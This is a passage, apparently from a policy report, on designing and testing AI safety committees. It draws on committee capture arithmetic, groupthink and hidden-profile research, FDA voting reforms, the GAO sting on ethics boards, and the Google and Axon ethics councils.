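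A committee that votes in one room needs only 2*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* captured ones. Everyone hears the same votes and can see who has not voted, so a captured member can't tell one colleague yes and another no. The honest members then only have to outnumber the captured ones, so a committee of five can withstand two. This assumes that the honest members agree with one another. If they are divided, a single captured vote can still change the result.

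A committee that decides through separate phone calls is more like the network. One person can tell each member that all the others have already agreed, which is close to what Altman allegedly did over Toner's resignation. A committee can prevent this by voting only in meetings, or by having members send signed votes to the whole group at the same time.

### Nine keys, two organisations

Counting members is misleading if several of them depend on the same organisation. Ronin, a network that handled cryptocurrency for the online game Axie Infinity, had nine *validators*, computers that each held a secret key for approving transactions. A withdrawal needed five keys. In March 2022 a thief obtained five and took cryptocurrency worth about $600 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

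Four of the five keys belonged to Sky Mavis, the company that made the game, and the fifth to a related organisation, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. The forcing number was five, but a thief had to compromise only two organisations. By the engineers' formula, nine validators can withstand at most two traitors, but Sky Mavis alone held four keys.

Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis responded by announcing it would require eight of nine keys for withdrawals and add validators. The eight-of-nine rule raises the forcing number to eight but cuts the blocking number to two, so anyone who controlled two keys could freeze withdrawals. The trade is sensible for a bridge that holds other people's money, because the owner can undo a freeze but not a theft. The same reasoning applies to an approval rule for dangerous models. More validators help only if different organisations hold the new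 keys.

Anyone judging a safety committee can make the same count by grouping members who share an employer, an appointer or a main source of income, then checking whether any group is large enough to force or block a decision. On the five-seat committee suggested earlier, the independent directors and an outside academy each choose two members, and those four choose the fifth. If a release needs three votes, either pair can force it by winning over the fifth member. If it needs four, either pair can block a release on its own, but neither can force one without a vote from the other pair.

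## Run the meeting so that members' knowledge and doubts come out

An honest and independent committee can still release an unsafe model if the member who knows about a problem never mentions it. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known explanation for this silence, *groupthink*, in which a close-knit group's drive for agreement suppresses doubts and alternatives.

### What tests of groupthink confirmed

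Janis studied four American decisions that ended badly: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two that went well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up to the failures.

He thought the most important condition for groupthink was *cohesion*, meaning that members like one another and want to belong. The other conditions were isolation from outside opinion, a leader who pushes a favourite answer, no methodical procedure, members with similar views, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem. He also listed eight symptoms. The group feels invulnerable, trusts its own morality, explains away warnings and stereotypes its opponents. Members censor themselves, put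 pressure on dissenters, wrongly believe that everyone agrees, and shield the group from unwelcome information.

Other researchers found little support for the idea that cohesion leads groups to make bad decisions. Esser (1998) reviewed the case studies and eleven laboratory studies in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. In one reanalysis of Janis's cases, cohesive groups made all eight decisions, but two of those decisions were good. A meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall link between cohesion and decision quality, though cohesion based on personal liking may do harm in large groups. In some experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less.

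Cohesion may harm decisions only in combination with something else, such as a threat. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues threatened some groups by telling them that trainers would show a video of any poor performance in class. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor a threat. Threatened groups did better when they had a ready excuse for failure. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) trace the history of the groupthink model and favour the view that groupthink is a group's attempt to protect a flattering picture of itself.

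Janis's claims about leaders and procedures held up better. In several experiments that Esser reviewed, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer facts or fewer solutions. When the leader stated a preference early, the group tended to accept it. In an analysis of ten historical cases, pressure for agreement was strongly linked to faults in a group's structure and procedure but only weakly to its cohesion. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed no symptoms of it, which researchers credited to its methodical procedure.

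All of this evidence has weaknesses. The people who analysed the historical cases knew how each decision had turned out, which makes warning signs easier to find. On one questionnaire for measuring the eight symptoms, the reliability scores for individual symptoms ran from only 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Ramon Aldag, a critic of the theory, wrote in The Psychologist that he and a colleague had counted at least four views of what "groupthink" means. The word is therefore a poor diagnosis of a particular committee. Still, a company has a fairly good reason to stop the chair from opening the discussion with an opinion, and no good reason to keep committee members strangers to one another.

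### Facts that only one member knows

Groups also miss important facts because members often don't share what only they know, a finding researchers have confirmed many times. In a *hidden profile*, the facts that point to the right choice are split among the members, while the facts that everyone knows point to a wrong one. The group can find the right choice only by pooling what its members know.

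Garold Stasser and William Titus first tested this in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the same facts were split among them.

Suppose three people have to decide whether to release a model. All three have read the company's summary, which gives four reasons for going ahead:

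- The model refused 98% of dangerous requests in the standard test.
- Outside testers found no critical flaw.
- An earlier version has caused no serious harm.
- The company can cut off a dangerous user within an hour.

Each member also knows two things that the others don't.

| Member | Facts that only this member knows |
|---|---|
| Security engineer | The model often complies if a user splits a dangerous request into small steps. The outside testers worked on an older build. |
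| Biologist | The standard test's questions are on the internet, so the model may have learned them. The model can solve a laboratory problem that defeated the earlier version. |
| Former regulator | The company sold the earlier version only to vetted customers. Nobody watches for misuse at weekends. |

All three members know the same four reasons to release the model, and each knows two reasons against that the others don't, so all three arrive in favour. Together they know six reasons against, which undermine all four reasons for release.

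Talking doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose each of three members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know comes up 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time, but a fact that only one knows comes up 40% of the time. On average, 3.1 reasons for release and 2.4 against come up in the meeting, so release still looks better. With five members, a fact that everyone knows comes up 92% of the time, while a fact that only one knows still comes up 40% of the time. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured something similar in three-person groups, which mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones.

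Members also repeat facts that support the option they already prefer, and groups often bargain over their members' first preferences without examining the facts. In a study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, one group found that its members all liked the same candidate and chose him without mentioning a single fact about any of the candidates.

A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups mentioned about two standard deviations more common information than unique information. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full facts. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the unique information. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, a hidden-profile experiment on directors, cites the meta-analysis as evidence that groups tend to stick with whatever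 most members preferred at the start.

The experimenters designed these tasks so that the shared facts were misleading. In ordinary life the shared facts are often right, so the figures overstate how often discussion fails. The overstatement may be smaller for a safety committee, because management usually wants the launch and, if it writes the summary, it chooses which facts everyone shares.

### Real disagreement and appointed critics

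Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps groups find a hidden profile. Groups of three students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, but each student saw only three of the good points and all three bad ones. Each of the other three candidates had four good points and six bad ones, but each student saw all the good points and only two of the bad ones. The students first chose privately, and the experimenters then grouped them by their choices.

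| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 100% |

The second row shows that disagreement helped even when nobody had the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. The result was the same whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

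The experiment's groups weren't assigned entirely at random, because the experimenters couldn't control how many students would prefer the best pilot. The students also knew that a correct answer existed, whereas a safety committee may never find out whether it was right. Disagreement often wasn't enough, since about three-quarters of the groups in the second row still failed. In Stasser and Titus's original study, an attempt to create disagreement didn't help at all.

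If a committee has no real disagreement, it can appoint a *devil's advocate*, a member whose job is to argue against the majority. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as a sincere dissenter. In the experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant saw arguments about how much compensation someone should receive. The participants believed other people had made the arguments, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the supposed people agreed with the participant. In some versions, a third argued for much higher compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The third person's arguments were identical in both cases.

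Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view, while sincere dissent led people to consider other views. A later study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. It compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose opinion didn't, and one whose opinion nobody knew. Sincere dissent did better than all three.

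An appointed critic may still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions, though the extra structure might explain part of the gain. For a safety committee, somebody who already disagrees is usually a better choice. A company that tests its models thoroughly will often have at least one such person on its evaluation staff.

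### Voting in turn and voting at once

Members can also hide what they know by copying earlier votes. Suppose five members vote aloud, one after another. Each is right 70% of the time and votes for whichever answer seems more likely. The first two vote to release. The third privately thinks the model is unsafe, but the two yes votes make the odds of safety 5.4 to 1, and the member's own doubt lowers them only to 2.3 to 1. The third member therefore votes yes, and so do the fourth and fifth, whatever they privately think.

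Voting in turn in this way makes the count misleading. It produces unanimous decisions 58% of the time, compared with 17% when members vote at the same time. A 5–0 vote for release then reflects only the first two members' judgments, so the odds that the model is safe are 5.4 to 1, compared with 69 to 1 for five independent votes. Voting in turn also weakens a strict threshold. If release needs four votes out of five, the committee approves 12.8% of unsafe models when members vote in turn and 3.1% when they vote at the same time.

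The FDA's drug and device panels let us test this reasoning on real experts. Until 2007, members announced their votes and reasons one by one around the table. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member to vote told the chair, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." From August 2007, members pressed buttons at the same time and explained their votes after the result was out.

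Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, studied 10,466 votes from before and after the change from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. The share of questions with unanimous results fell from 48% to 29%. To estimate how much of the earlier agreement came from copying, they built a model in which some members rely only on their own information and others also consider earlier votes. They used the simultaneous votes to measure how members behaved when they couldn't copy, and the exact order of the older votes to measure how much members followed one another. They estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only 9% of votes cast in turn went against the member's own judgment.

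Nine votes in a hundred is much less copying than in the five-member example. Newham and Midjord estimated that each member's private information was right about 80% of the time, and members who are more certain have less reason to follow others. Temporary panel members were more likely to follow than regular ones (55% compared with 38%). A safety committee that brings in a specialist for one decision should therefore take particular care that the specialist doesn't vote last.

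Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, think the change improved the discussion before the vote even more than the vote itself. Members who must vote without hearing each other's reasons have to ask for them beforehand, when they might otherwise have stayed quiet. Chan and Markou analysed the transcripts of 563 FDA meetings held between 1999 and 2016, using software that places words with similar meanings close together to measure the range of each discussion. After the change, discussions covered more topics, members spoke for more equal lengths of time and they put more of their questions to one another. The broader discussions accounted for about half of the fall in unanimous votes.

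The drugs that panels recommended also had fewer safety and effectiveness problems after approval. Of those that the FDA approved, 8.6% of the earlier group were withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness, compared with 3.4% of the later group. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, the share that later needed one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. Panels recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so the improvement didn't come simply from their becoming stricter.

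This is the best evidence on how a committee should vote, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Every panel changed at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules. There were only eleven withdrawals in all. Newer drugs have also had less time for problems to appear, and when Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

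Two of their smaller findings matter for choosing members. Panels whose members had sat together more often had broader discussions, which is consistent with the evidence against cohesion being weak. Panels with larger declared conflicts of interest also had broader discussions, probably because the FDA makes exceptions mainly for people with rare expertise. This is another reason to let such experts brief a committee without voting.

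Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analysed meetings from 1997 to 2005 at which the FDA's heart-device panel split its vote. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. The early speakers may have persuaded the others, though the result doesn't show who should speak first.

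### When everyone reads the same summary

None of these methods can bring out a fact that no member knows. Suppose management's summary covers 80% of the serious problems in a test report. A committee that reads only the summary misses the other 20%, whether it has three members or nine. If one member also reads the full report and spots half of what the summary left out, the committee misses 10%. Three such readers working independently would reduce that to 2.5%, as long as they speak up.

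The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows what can happen when decision-makers get only a summary. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had advised against launching in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original written advice or the recent trouble with the joints that failed. Esser's review lists the launch as a confirmed case of groupthink, but open discussion among those officials would not have revealed advice that none of them had seen.

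An AI safety committee therefore needs direct access to the people who test the models. Members should be able to call them without asking management, read their raw results, and hear from them without their managers in the room. These testers also need protection from punishment for what they tell the committee. The case for this rests on accidents like Challenger and on the arithmetic above, because it is hard to test by experiment.

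AI tools can create the same problem in a less visible way. If five members each ask the same model to condense a 300-page report, anything the model leaves out is missing from all five summaries, although each member may feel well prepared and independent. Using different models helps only partly, because their errors can be correlated, as Li and Hai measured. The risk is greater if members use the company's own models, which may miss the same problems as the model under review.

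Members can reduce the risk by changing what they ask the tool to do. An AI model could list findings in the full report that are missing from management's summary, and a member could check each one against the report. Each member could also read a different part of the report without any tool. An AI model could argue against release too, but Nemeth's results suggest that it would change fewer minds than a worried engineer, because members would know that nobody in the room held that view.

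### A procedure for one release decision

The table sets out the steps in order and how much evidence supports each.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Members question the evaluation team directly | Case evidence, such as Challenger |
| Members can call outside experts without management's approval | Weak: case studies support it, but the one laboratory study of isolated groups had mixed results |
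| Each member writes down a judgment and the facts behind it before the meeting | Indirect: early disagreement helps, and writing preserves it |
| Junior members speak first and the chair speaks last | Indirect: groups tend to accept a view that the leader states early |
| Everyone votes at the same time | The strongest: thousands of FDA votes, though without a comparison group |
| Each member's reasons go on record | Mixed: it helped in some experiments |

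If members begin by reading out their verdicts, the meeting can turn into the bargaining over first preferences that makes hidden-profile groups fail. Chan and Markou recommend that committees "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments" until the vote. A secretary could collect the written judgments and circulate the facts in them without names or verdicts. In the three-person example, members would then see all six reasons against release before anyone spoke.

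The secretary would also know whether the members agree. If they all favour release before the meeting, the committee is in the same position as the groups that found the best pilot only 7% of the time. Many unanimous committees will be right, since most models may well be safe enough. But the secretary could respond to early agreement by inviting the evaluator with the most serious doubts and allowing more time.

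Recording reasons works by making members accountable. In an experiment by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, groups that expected to answer for their decision found it harder to agree, but they decided better and took fewer risks, especially when members were accountable as individuals. A second experiment found similar effects for men but not for women. Kroon and colleagues also argued that accountability helps groups that fear failure but does little for groups carried away by the hope of success. A company close to a profitable launch is more likely to have the second problem. An outside lawyer should store the recorded reasons and individual votes, because members may hold back if management can read them.

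A committee with only a day to decide can still do most of this. Members can write down their judgments in the first 20 minutes of the meeting, and voting at the same time takes a minute. Access to the evaluation team is harder to arrange at short notice, particularly if management is pushing for a quick decision, so the charter should grant it permanently.

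## Check whether the committee works

A committee can follow every step of that procedure and still approve whatever management sends it, and its results may not show this for years. Suppose a company sends its committee six models a year and one in fifty is unsafe. The committee will face an unsafe model about once every eight years, and if it releases that model, it may be lucky and cause no harm. Anyone judging the committee therefore needs evidence besides its results.

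### Why a run of yes votes proves little

Suppose a careful committee would refuse one proposal in 20, while a useless one would refuse none. The careful committee has a 60% chance of approving ten proposals in a row. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the committee was useless should raise that only to 29% after ten approvals.

Unanimous approval can also mean that management fixed the models before the vote because it expected the committee to object. A committee with real power may therefore never have to refuse anything. The voting record alone won't show whether a committee is like this or would approve anything, but the files behind the votes often will.

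| Explanation for unanimous approval | What the files would probably contain |
|---|---|
| The proposals were sound | Test results well inside the company's own limits, and outside testers who agree |
| Management settled the problems before the vote | Earlier drafts with weaker safeguards, postponed votes, withdrawn requests |
| The committee never refuses | Proposals that pass unchanged, few questions, some results close to the limits |

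### How often ordinary boards disagree

For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read board minutes, which outsiders almost never see. The minutes came from 155 board meetings and 247 board-committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, and covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. At least one director dissented or abstained in only 2.5% of decisions. Boards rejected the chief executive's proposal outright in 0.9% of cases and partly in another 1.5%.

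The directors disagreed more than these figures suggest. They often argued during the discussion, but the minority then voted with the majority. At two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's budget was much too high. One board demanded a new budget with large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that the board's interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the original budget. Someone who saw only the result of that vote would think the board agreed with the budget.

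Requests for information were more common than dissent and varied more between companies. On average, boards asked for more information on 8% of issues, but the figure ranged from 1% at one company to 21% at another. Two boards approved similar early retirement plans, but only one checked the details first. The other approved its plan almost at once, after the chief executive gave a single cost figure without explaining the assumptions behind it. The board that checked asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire in their place, and approved the plan only after it got the answers at its next meeting.

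The 2.5% rate of split votes is a low baseline for a safety committee, because company boards vote on many routine matters, such as approving the minutes, and the chief executive attended almost every meeting. The FDA's drug panels, which get harder questions, split on 71% of them once members voted simultaneously. If votes are independent, a board that splits 2.5% of the time has a 60% chance of 20 unanimous votes in a row, while a panel that splits 71% of the time has only a 2% chance of three in a row. Deciding whether to release a powerful new model is more like a drug panel's question than a board's routine business, so a long unanimous record should be more worrying at a safety committee than at an ordinary board.

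In the Israeli minutes, each extra director at a meeting also made a split vote about 28% more likely, so a committee of four should split less often than a drug panel of a dozen.

### The fake study that passed 7–0

A direct way to test whether a committee catches bad proposals is to send it one. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, did this to commercial ethics boards that review medical experiments on people. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the investigators invented a medical-device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel that surgeons would leave inside women's bodies after an operation. The gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of high-risk devices.

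The investigators chose three boards because their paperwork looked lightest, and sent them the study. Two refused to approve it. One asked for the animal test results that the study mentioned, which didn't exist, and an employee later called the study "junk". The other voted unanimously against it, and a member described it as the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB of Colorado, asked for a consent form in simpler language and then approved the study 7–0. The board described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe".

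Coast's members had made little effort to look, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a March 2009 hearing. A doctor on the board wondered whether the FDA had really cleared the gel, as the application claimed, but told colleagues that the answer wouldn't change his recommendation, and nobody checked. The chair voted yes without reading the whole study, and the board usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a study. Five months later, after Congress asked about the study, Coast's staff discovered within a few hours that it was a sham.

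Coast's record had already pointed to a problem. According to documents that Representative Ed Markey cited at the hearing, the board had approved all 356 studies it considered in five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed this, saying he thought the figures came from a set of audits and that audits had overturned some approvals. If Markey's numbers are right, they are far stronger evidence than ten approvals would be that the board rarely refused studies. A board that refused just one study in 100 would have only about a 3% chance of approving 356 in a row.

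According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), Coast agreed to review no new studies of FDA-regulated products and to let no new participants join about 300 existing ones. The agency said it had no specific knowledge that any of those studies was unsafe. Two weeks later, Koustas (2009) reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* that several large customers had left and that Coast had announced it would close. An AI safety committee wouldn't face this kind of penalty, because its only customer is the company it oversees.

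The test can't show how common such boards were. The investigators looked for lenient ones, and even in a random sample, one approval out of three would be consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. None of the three boards, including the careful ones, questioned the forged licence.

The investigators also registered a fake ethics board with the US health department, whose staff didn't check whether such registrations were accurate. The board's president was a dog named Trooper. Surveys of which AI companies have a safety committee similarly rely on what the companies write about themselves.

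### How to test an AI safety committee

An outside reviewer could test the committee by planting a serious flaw in the papers for a real decision, since members who know the company's launch schedule would recognize an invented model. For example, the summary could state that testers examined the final version of the model, while an appendix showed that they examined an older one. The reviewer would reveal the flaw straight after the vote, before anyone acted on the decision. Members should agree in advance to such tests without knowing when they will happen, and management shouldn't design them.

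One test is not enough, because a committee that catches planted flaws half the time will pass a single test half the time. It will pass three tests in a row 12.5% of the time and five 3% of the time. Failures also show what went wrong in the review, such as that nobody opened the appendix. But a planted flaw tests only whether members look, not whether they would hold out against a chief executive who wants the launch, which is where the second Israeli board gave way.

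A committee can also use forecasts to get feedback without waiting for a disaster. At each vote, members could write down the probability of certain events in the next three months, such as a user publishing a way around the model's safeguards. If they give each of 30 such events a 10% chance and 12 happen, the committee is underestimating the risks it can check, and it is probably underestimating the ones it can't check too.

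### Google's nine-day council

Some committees break down before anyone can test them. Google announced an outside AI council on 26 March 2019 (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). Its eight members were to advise on questions such as facial recognition, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Bryson (2019), one of the members, described them as people who knew things Google didn't and were likely to say exactly what they thought.

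One person declined the invitation to join Google's ethics council within a week. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, over her views on gay and transgender people, immigrants and the environment. James was the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 4 April, Google ended the council with a note at the top of the original announcement.

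The council reviewed nothing, so its record contains no evidence about the quality of its advice. It does show how little protects an advisory body that depends on the company's goodwill. Google could have kept the other members or defended its choice, but closing the council was easier. A charter that requires a full board vote and published reasons to dissolve a committee would at least make closing one slower.

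### Axon's board and its drones

Axon's AI Ethics Board lasted four years and had several successes. Its first report described its job as advising the company, not approving products. Axon nevertheless kept facial recognition off its body cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. It also adopted nearly all the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, its camera system for police cars, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

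In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings, a use the board had never considered. Nine members resigned on 6 June, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Since eight members had opposed the trial, at least one of the nine had probably voted for it.

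Schuett and colleagues counted eleven board members, but the former members' own account, the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*, gives twelve. Twelve is more likely because it matches the 8–4 vote, so probably three members stayed, not two, which is still well short of a majority.

The resignations drew attention to the plan, but they may not have caused Axon to pause it. Al-Sibai's *Most of Company's Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones* implies that Axon was already dropping the school plan when the members left, while The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) puts the pause after the resignations.

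The pause also didn't end the project. By September 2023 Axon had shipped no armed drones, but it still described them as a long-term opportunity and had bought a Belgian company that makes military and police drones. It had replaced the board with a council led by one of its executive vice presidents. The Markup found no public reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports appeared to be gone.

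A resignation can warn the public and take away the credibility that a committee lends to a company. It can't stop a product by itself, and members who leave lose their access to information and let the company choose their successors. If a release needs the committee's approval, enough resignations can block it by breaking the quorum, but if a release goes ahead unless the committee votes to stop it, resignations remove the members most likely to vote for a halt. Members who disagree with one decision can usually do more by staying and recording a dissent, while members whom the company no longer consults have less to lose by leaving. Departing members can explain their reasons only if their contracts allow it, so a charter should let them publish those reasons, without details that would help someone misuse a model.

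### Indicators to track

A committee should track several measures of whether it works, because no single number can settle the question. A worrying result on any of them can reveal a particular failure, but it can also have an innocent explanation.

| Indicator | Failure it can reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and conditions imposed | A committee that never says no | Management fixes problems before the vote |
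| Time from request to vote | Members who vote without reading the evidence | A minor update to a model they already know |
| Attendance | A few members decide for everyone, or some stay away to block a vote | Meetings at short notice |
| Days with an empty seat | An appointer who benefits from the vacancy | Few qualified people without conflicts |
| Late papers | Management controls what members can know | Tests that overran |
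| Decisions taken without the committee | A company that bypasses it | Releases too small for the charter to cover |
| Published dissents | If there are none, members who can't or daren't disagree openly | Members who really do agree |

The Israeli minutes suggest adding requests for more information, which separated active boards from passive ones better than votes did.

Coast would have done badly on the first two indicators. A 300-page test report takes ten hours to read at two minutes a page, so a part-time member who has to vote within 48 hours has probably not read it. Axon's board would have done well on refusals and dissents until the week it collapsed. The warning sign was that the company made a decision without it. This is probably the most serious indicator in the table because it makes all the others irrelevant. It is also fairly easy to check by comparing the company's list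 of launches with the committee's agendas.

A company shouldn't set targets for these numbers. A committee that has to refuse one proposal in ten will find something harmless to refuse.

### What AI companies disclose

Outsiders can follow only a few of these indicators at the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, empty seats are the easiest to follow because the company names its directors and trustees. OpenAI has named the members of its safety committee but hasn't said how many seats the committee has. OpenAI's 2024 statement about the committee and Anthropic's 2023 description of its trust both explain what powers these bodies have, but neither gives figures for refusals, attendance or late papers.

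Kolter declined in 2025 to say whether OpenAI's committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, and the question remains open. Stokel-Walker points out that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it, and Kolter's silence is consistent with the committee having postponed several launches or none. Even a full list of votes might not settle the matter, because a request for two more weeks of testing can delay a model without a vote.

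Anthropic will have to disclose a little more now that investors can trade its shares. US rules require listed companies to name directors who attended fewer than 75% of their board and committee meetings. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must report it within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. These rules cover the board's safety and risk committee, but not the trustees, who aren't directors.

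Companies could publish much more without revealing anything dangerous. A yearly statement might say that the committee reviewed nine releases, imposed conditions on four, postponed one, and received one set of papers late, and that nothing launched without a review. An outside auditor with access to the minutes could confirm the figures, and the board reviews planned under the White House accord would be a good time to publish the first set. With so few releases a year, readers might guess which model the committee had postponed, but a company could publish the figures a year late if that mattered.

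## Three worked compositions: a board safety committee, an advisory panel and a model review board

Suppose an AI company releases six major models a year and makes about 50 smaller changes, such as opening an existing model to new customers. It has nine directors, two of whom are managers. It wants staff to review every change, outsiders to comment on the major models, and directors to decide whether to release them. The designs below are proposals that nobody has tested as a whole. The calculations use invented accuracy figures and assume that each person is available for 85% of meetings, independently of the others.

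### The board safety committee

The committee consists of five directors, and a major model needs four yes votes.

| Choice | Rule | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Approval rule: no vote, no release | A wrongful block is easier to undo than a wrongful release | A slow committee delays every launch |
| Size | Five directors, no managers | A doubter will often have an ally | Little room for specialists |
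| Threshold | Four yes votes, however many attend | Management needs four captured members to force a release | Two members can block any model |
| Quorum | Four of the five seats | Fewer than four people couldn't approve anything | Vacancies slow releases |
| Alternates | Two directors, in a fixed order | Five people can nearly always vote | Two more people must read every report |
| Appointment | Independent directors choose two members, an outside academy chooses two, and those four choose the fifth | Nobody fills a majority alone | The academy needs a right to elect two directors |
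| Removal | For listed causes only, after an outside arbitrator agrees | Members can refuse a launch without risking their seats | A poor member stays until the term ends |
| Procedure | Test results ten working days ahead, written judgments, simultaneous vote | Members bring their own doubts to the meeting | Two weeks for each release |

A four-vote requirement is difficult for part-time directors to meet. The two alternates raise the chance that at least four people are available from 83.5% to 98.8%.

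A meeting of four meets the quorum but is much stricter than a meeting of five, because all four must vote yes. If members are right 70% of the time, four voters approve 24% of safe models and five approve 53%. The chair should therefore call in alternates until five people can vote. All five regular members can attend only 44% of the time, but at least five of the seven members and alternates can attend 93% of the time. Using alternates raises a safe model's chance of approval at the first meeting from 33% to 50%.

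That still leaves half of safe models waiting. More accurate members would help most. If each member is right 85% of the time, a full committee blocks 16.5% of safe models, compared with 47.2% at 70% accuracy. Spending on technical staff and direct access to testers is therefore the best way to keep a strict threshold while blocking fewer safe models.

A second hearing also helps if management brings new test results. If members judge the new evidence independently of their earlier votes, one resubmission cuts wrongful blocks from 47.2% to 22.3% and raises wrongful releases from 3.1% to 6.1%. A second vote on the same evidence would mostly give management another chance to pressure the members, so the charter should forbid it. When members refuse a release, they should name the tests that could change the result.

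The four-vote rule has a forcing number of four and a blocking number of two, so it is strongest against the most likely kind of capture, by a management that wants to launch. But two members who oppose every model could stop the company's releases, and the company couldn't remove them for an honest opinion.

Models already in use need a different rule. Three votes should be enough to withdraw a model, and a subcommittee of two should be able to pause it for a week while the other members assemble.

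The greatest obstacle is finding enough directors. Only directors can sit on a Delaware board committee, so five members and two alternates would take all seven of this company's non-management directors. Anthropic's board has seven seats, two of them held by Dario and Daniela Amodei, so it couldn't fill this committee. Delaware's ordinary rules for staggered boards also limit directors' terms to three years, and a longer term would need a special class of shares.

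A smaller board could appoint four members and one alternate and require three votes. This requires five non-management directors, and at least three of them are available 97.3% of the time. This committee would block fewer safe models than the five-member committee but release more unsafe ones, and management would need to capture only three members.

### The advisory panel

A panel that only advises can be useful even when its members disagree, because one member who spots a flaw can put it in the report. If each member independently has a 20% chance of spotting a particular flaw, at least one of five will find it 67% of the time, and at least one of twelve 93% of the time. Breadth therefore matters more than it does on a voting committee, while quorum matters less because a small meeting can't release anything.

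Meta's Oversight Board, the best-known outside panel in the technology industry, reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It can overrule Meta on individual posts but can only make recommendations about policy, which Meta must answer. The Oversight Board (2026) listed 20 members in July. Five-member panels decide most cases, so each member hears about a quarter of them. A majority of the full board can reject a panel's draft decision and have a new panel hear the case.

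Some of its smaller rules are worth copying. Schuett and colleagues report that members can't abstain when they deliberate on a case, and can't ask someone else to vote for them. In-person meetings need eight weeks' notice, but remote meetings need two days, or less in an emergency.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts the members. Carozza says in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that the trust is irrevocable and that Meta has committed enough to cover operations through 2028, so Meta can't punish a ruling by taking the money back. But Meta still decides whether to renew the funding, and members will know that as the money runs down. An AI company could reduce this pressure by topping up the trust every year so that it always holds three years' costs.

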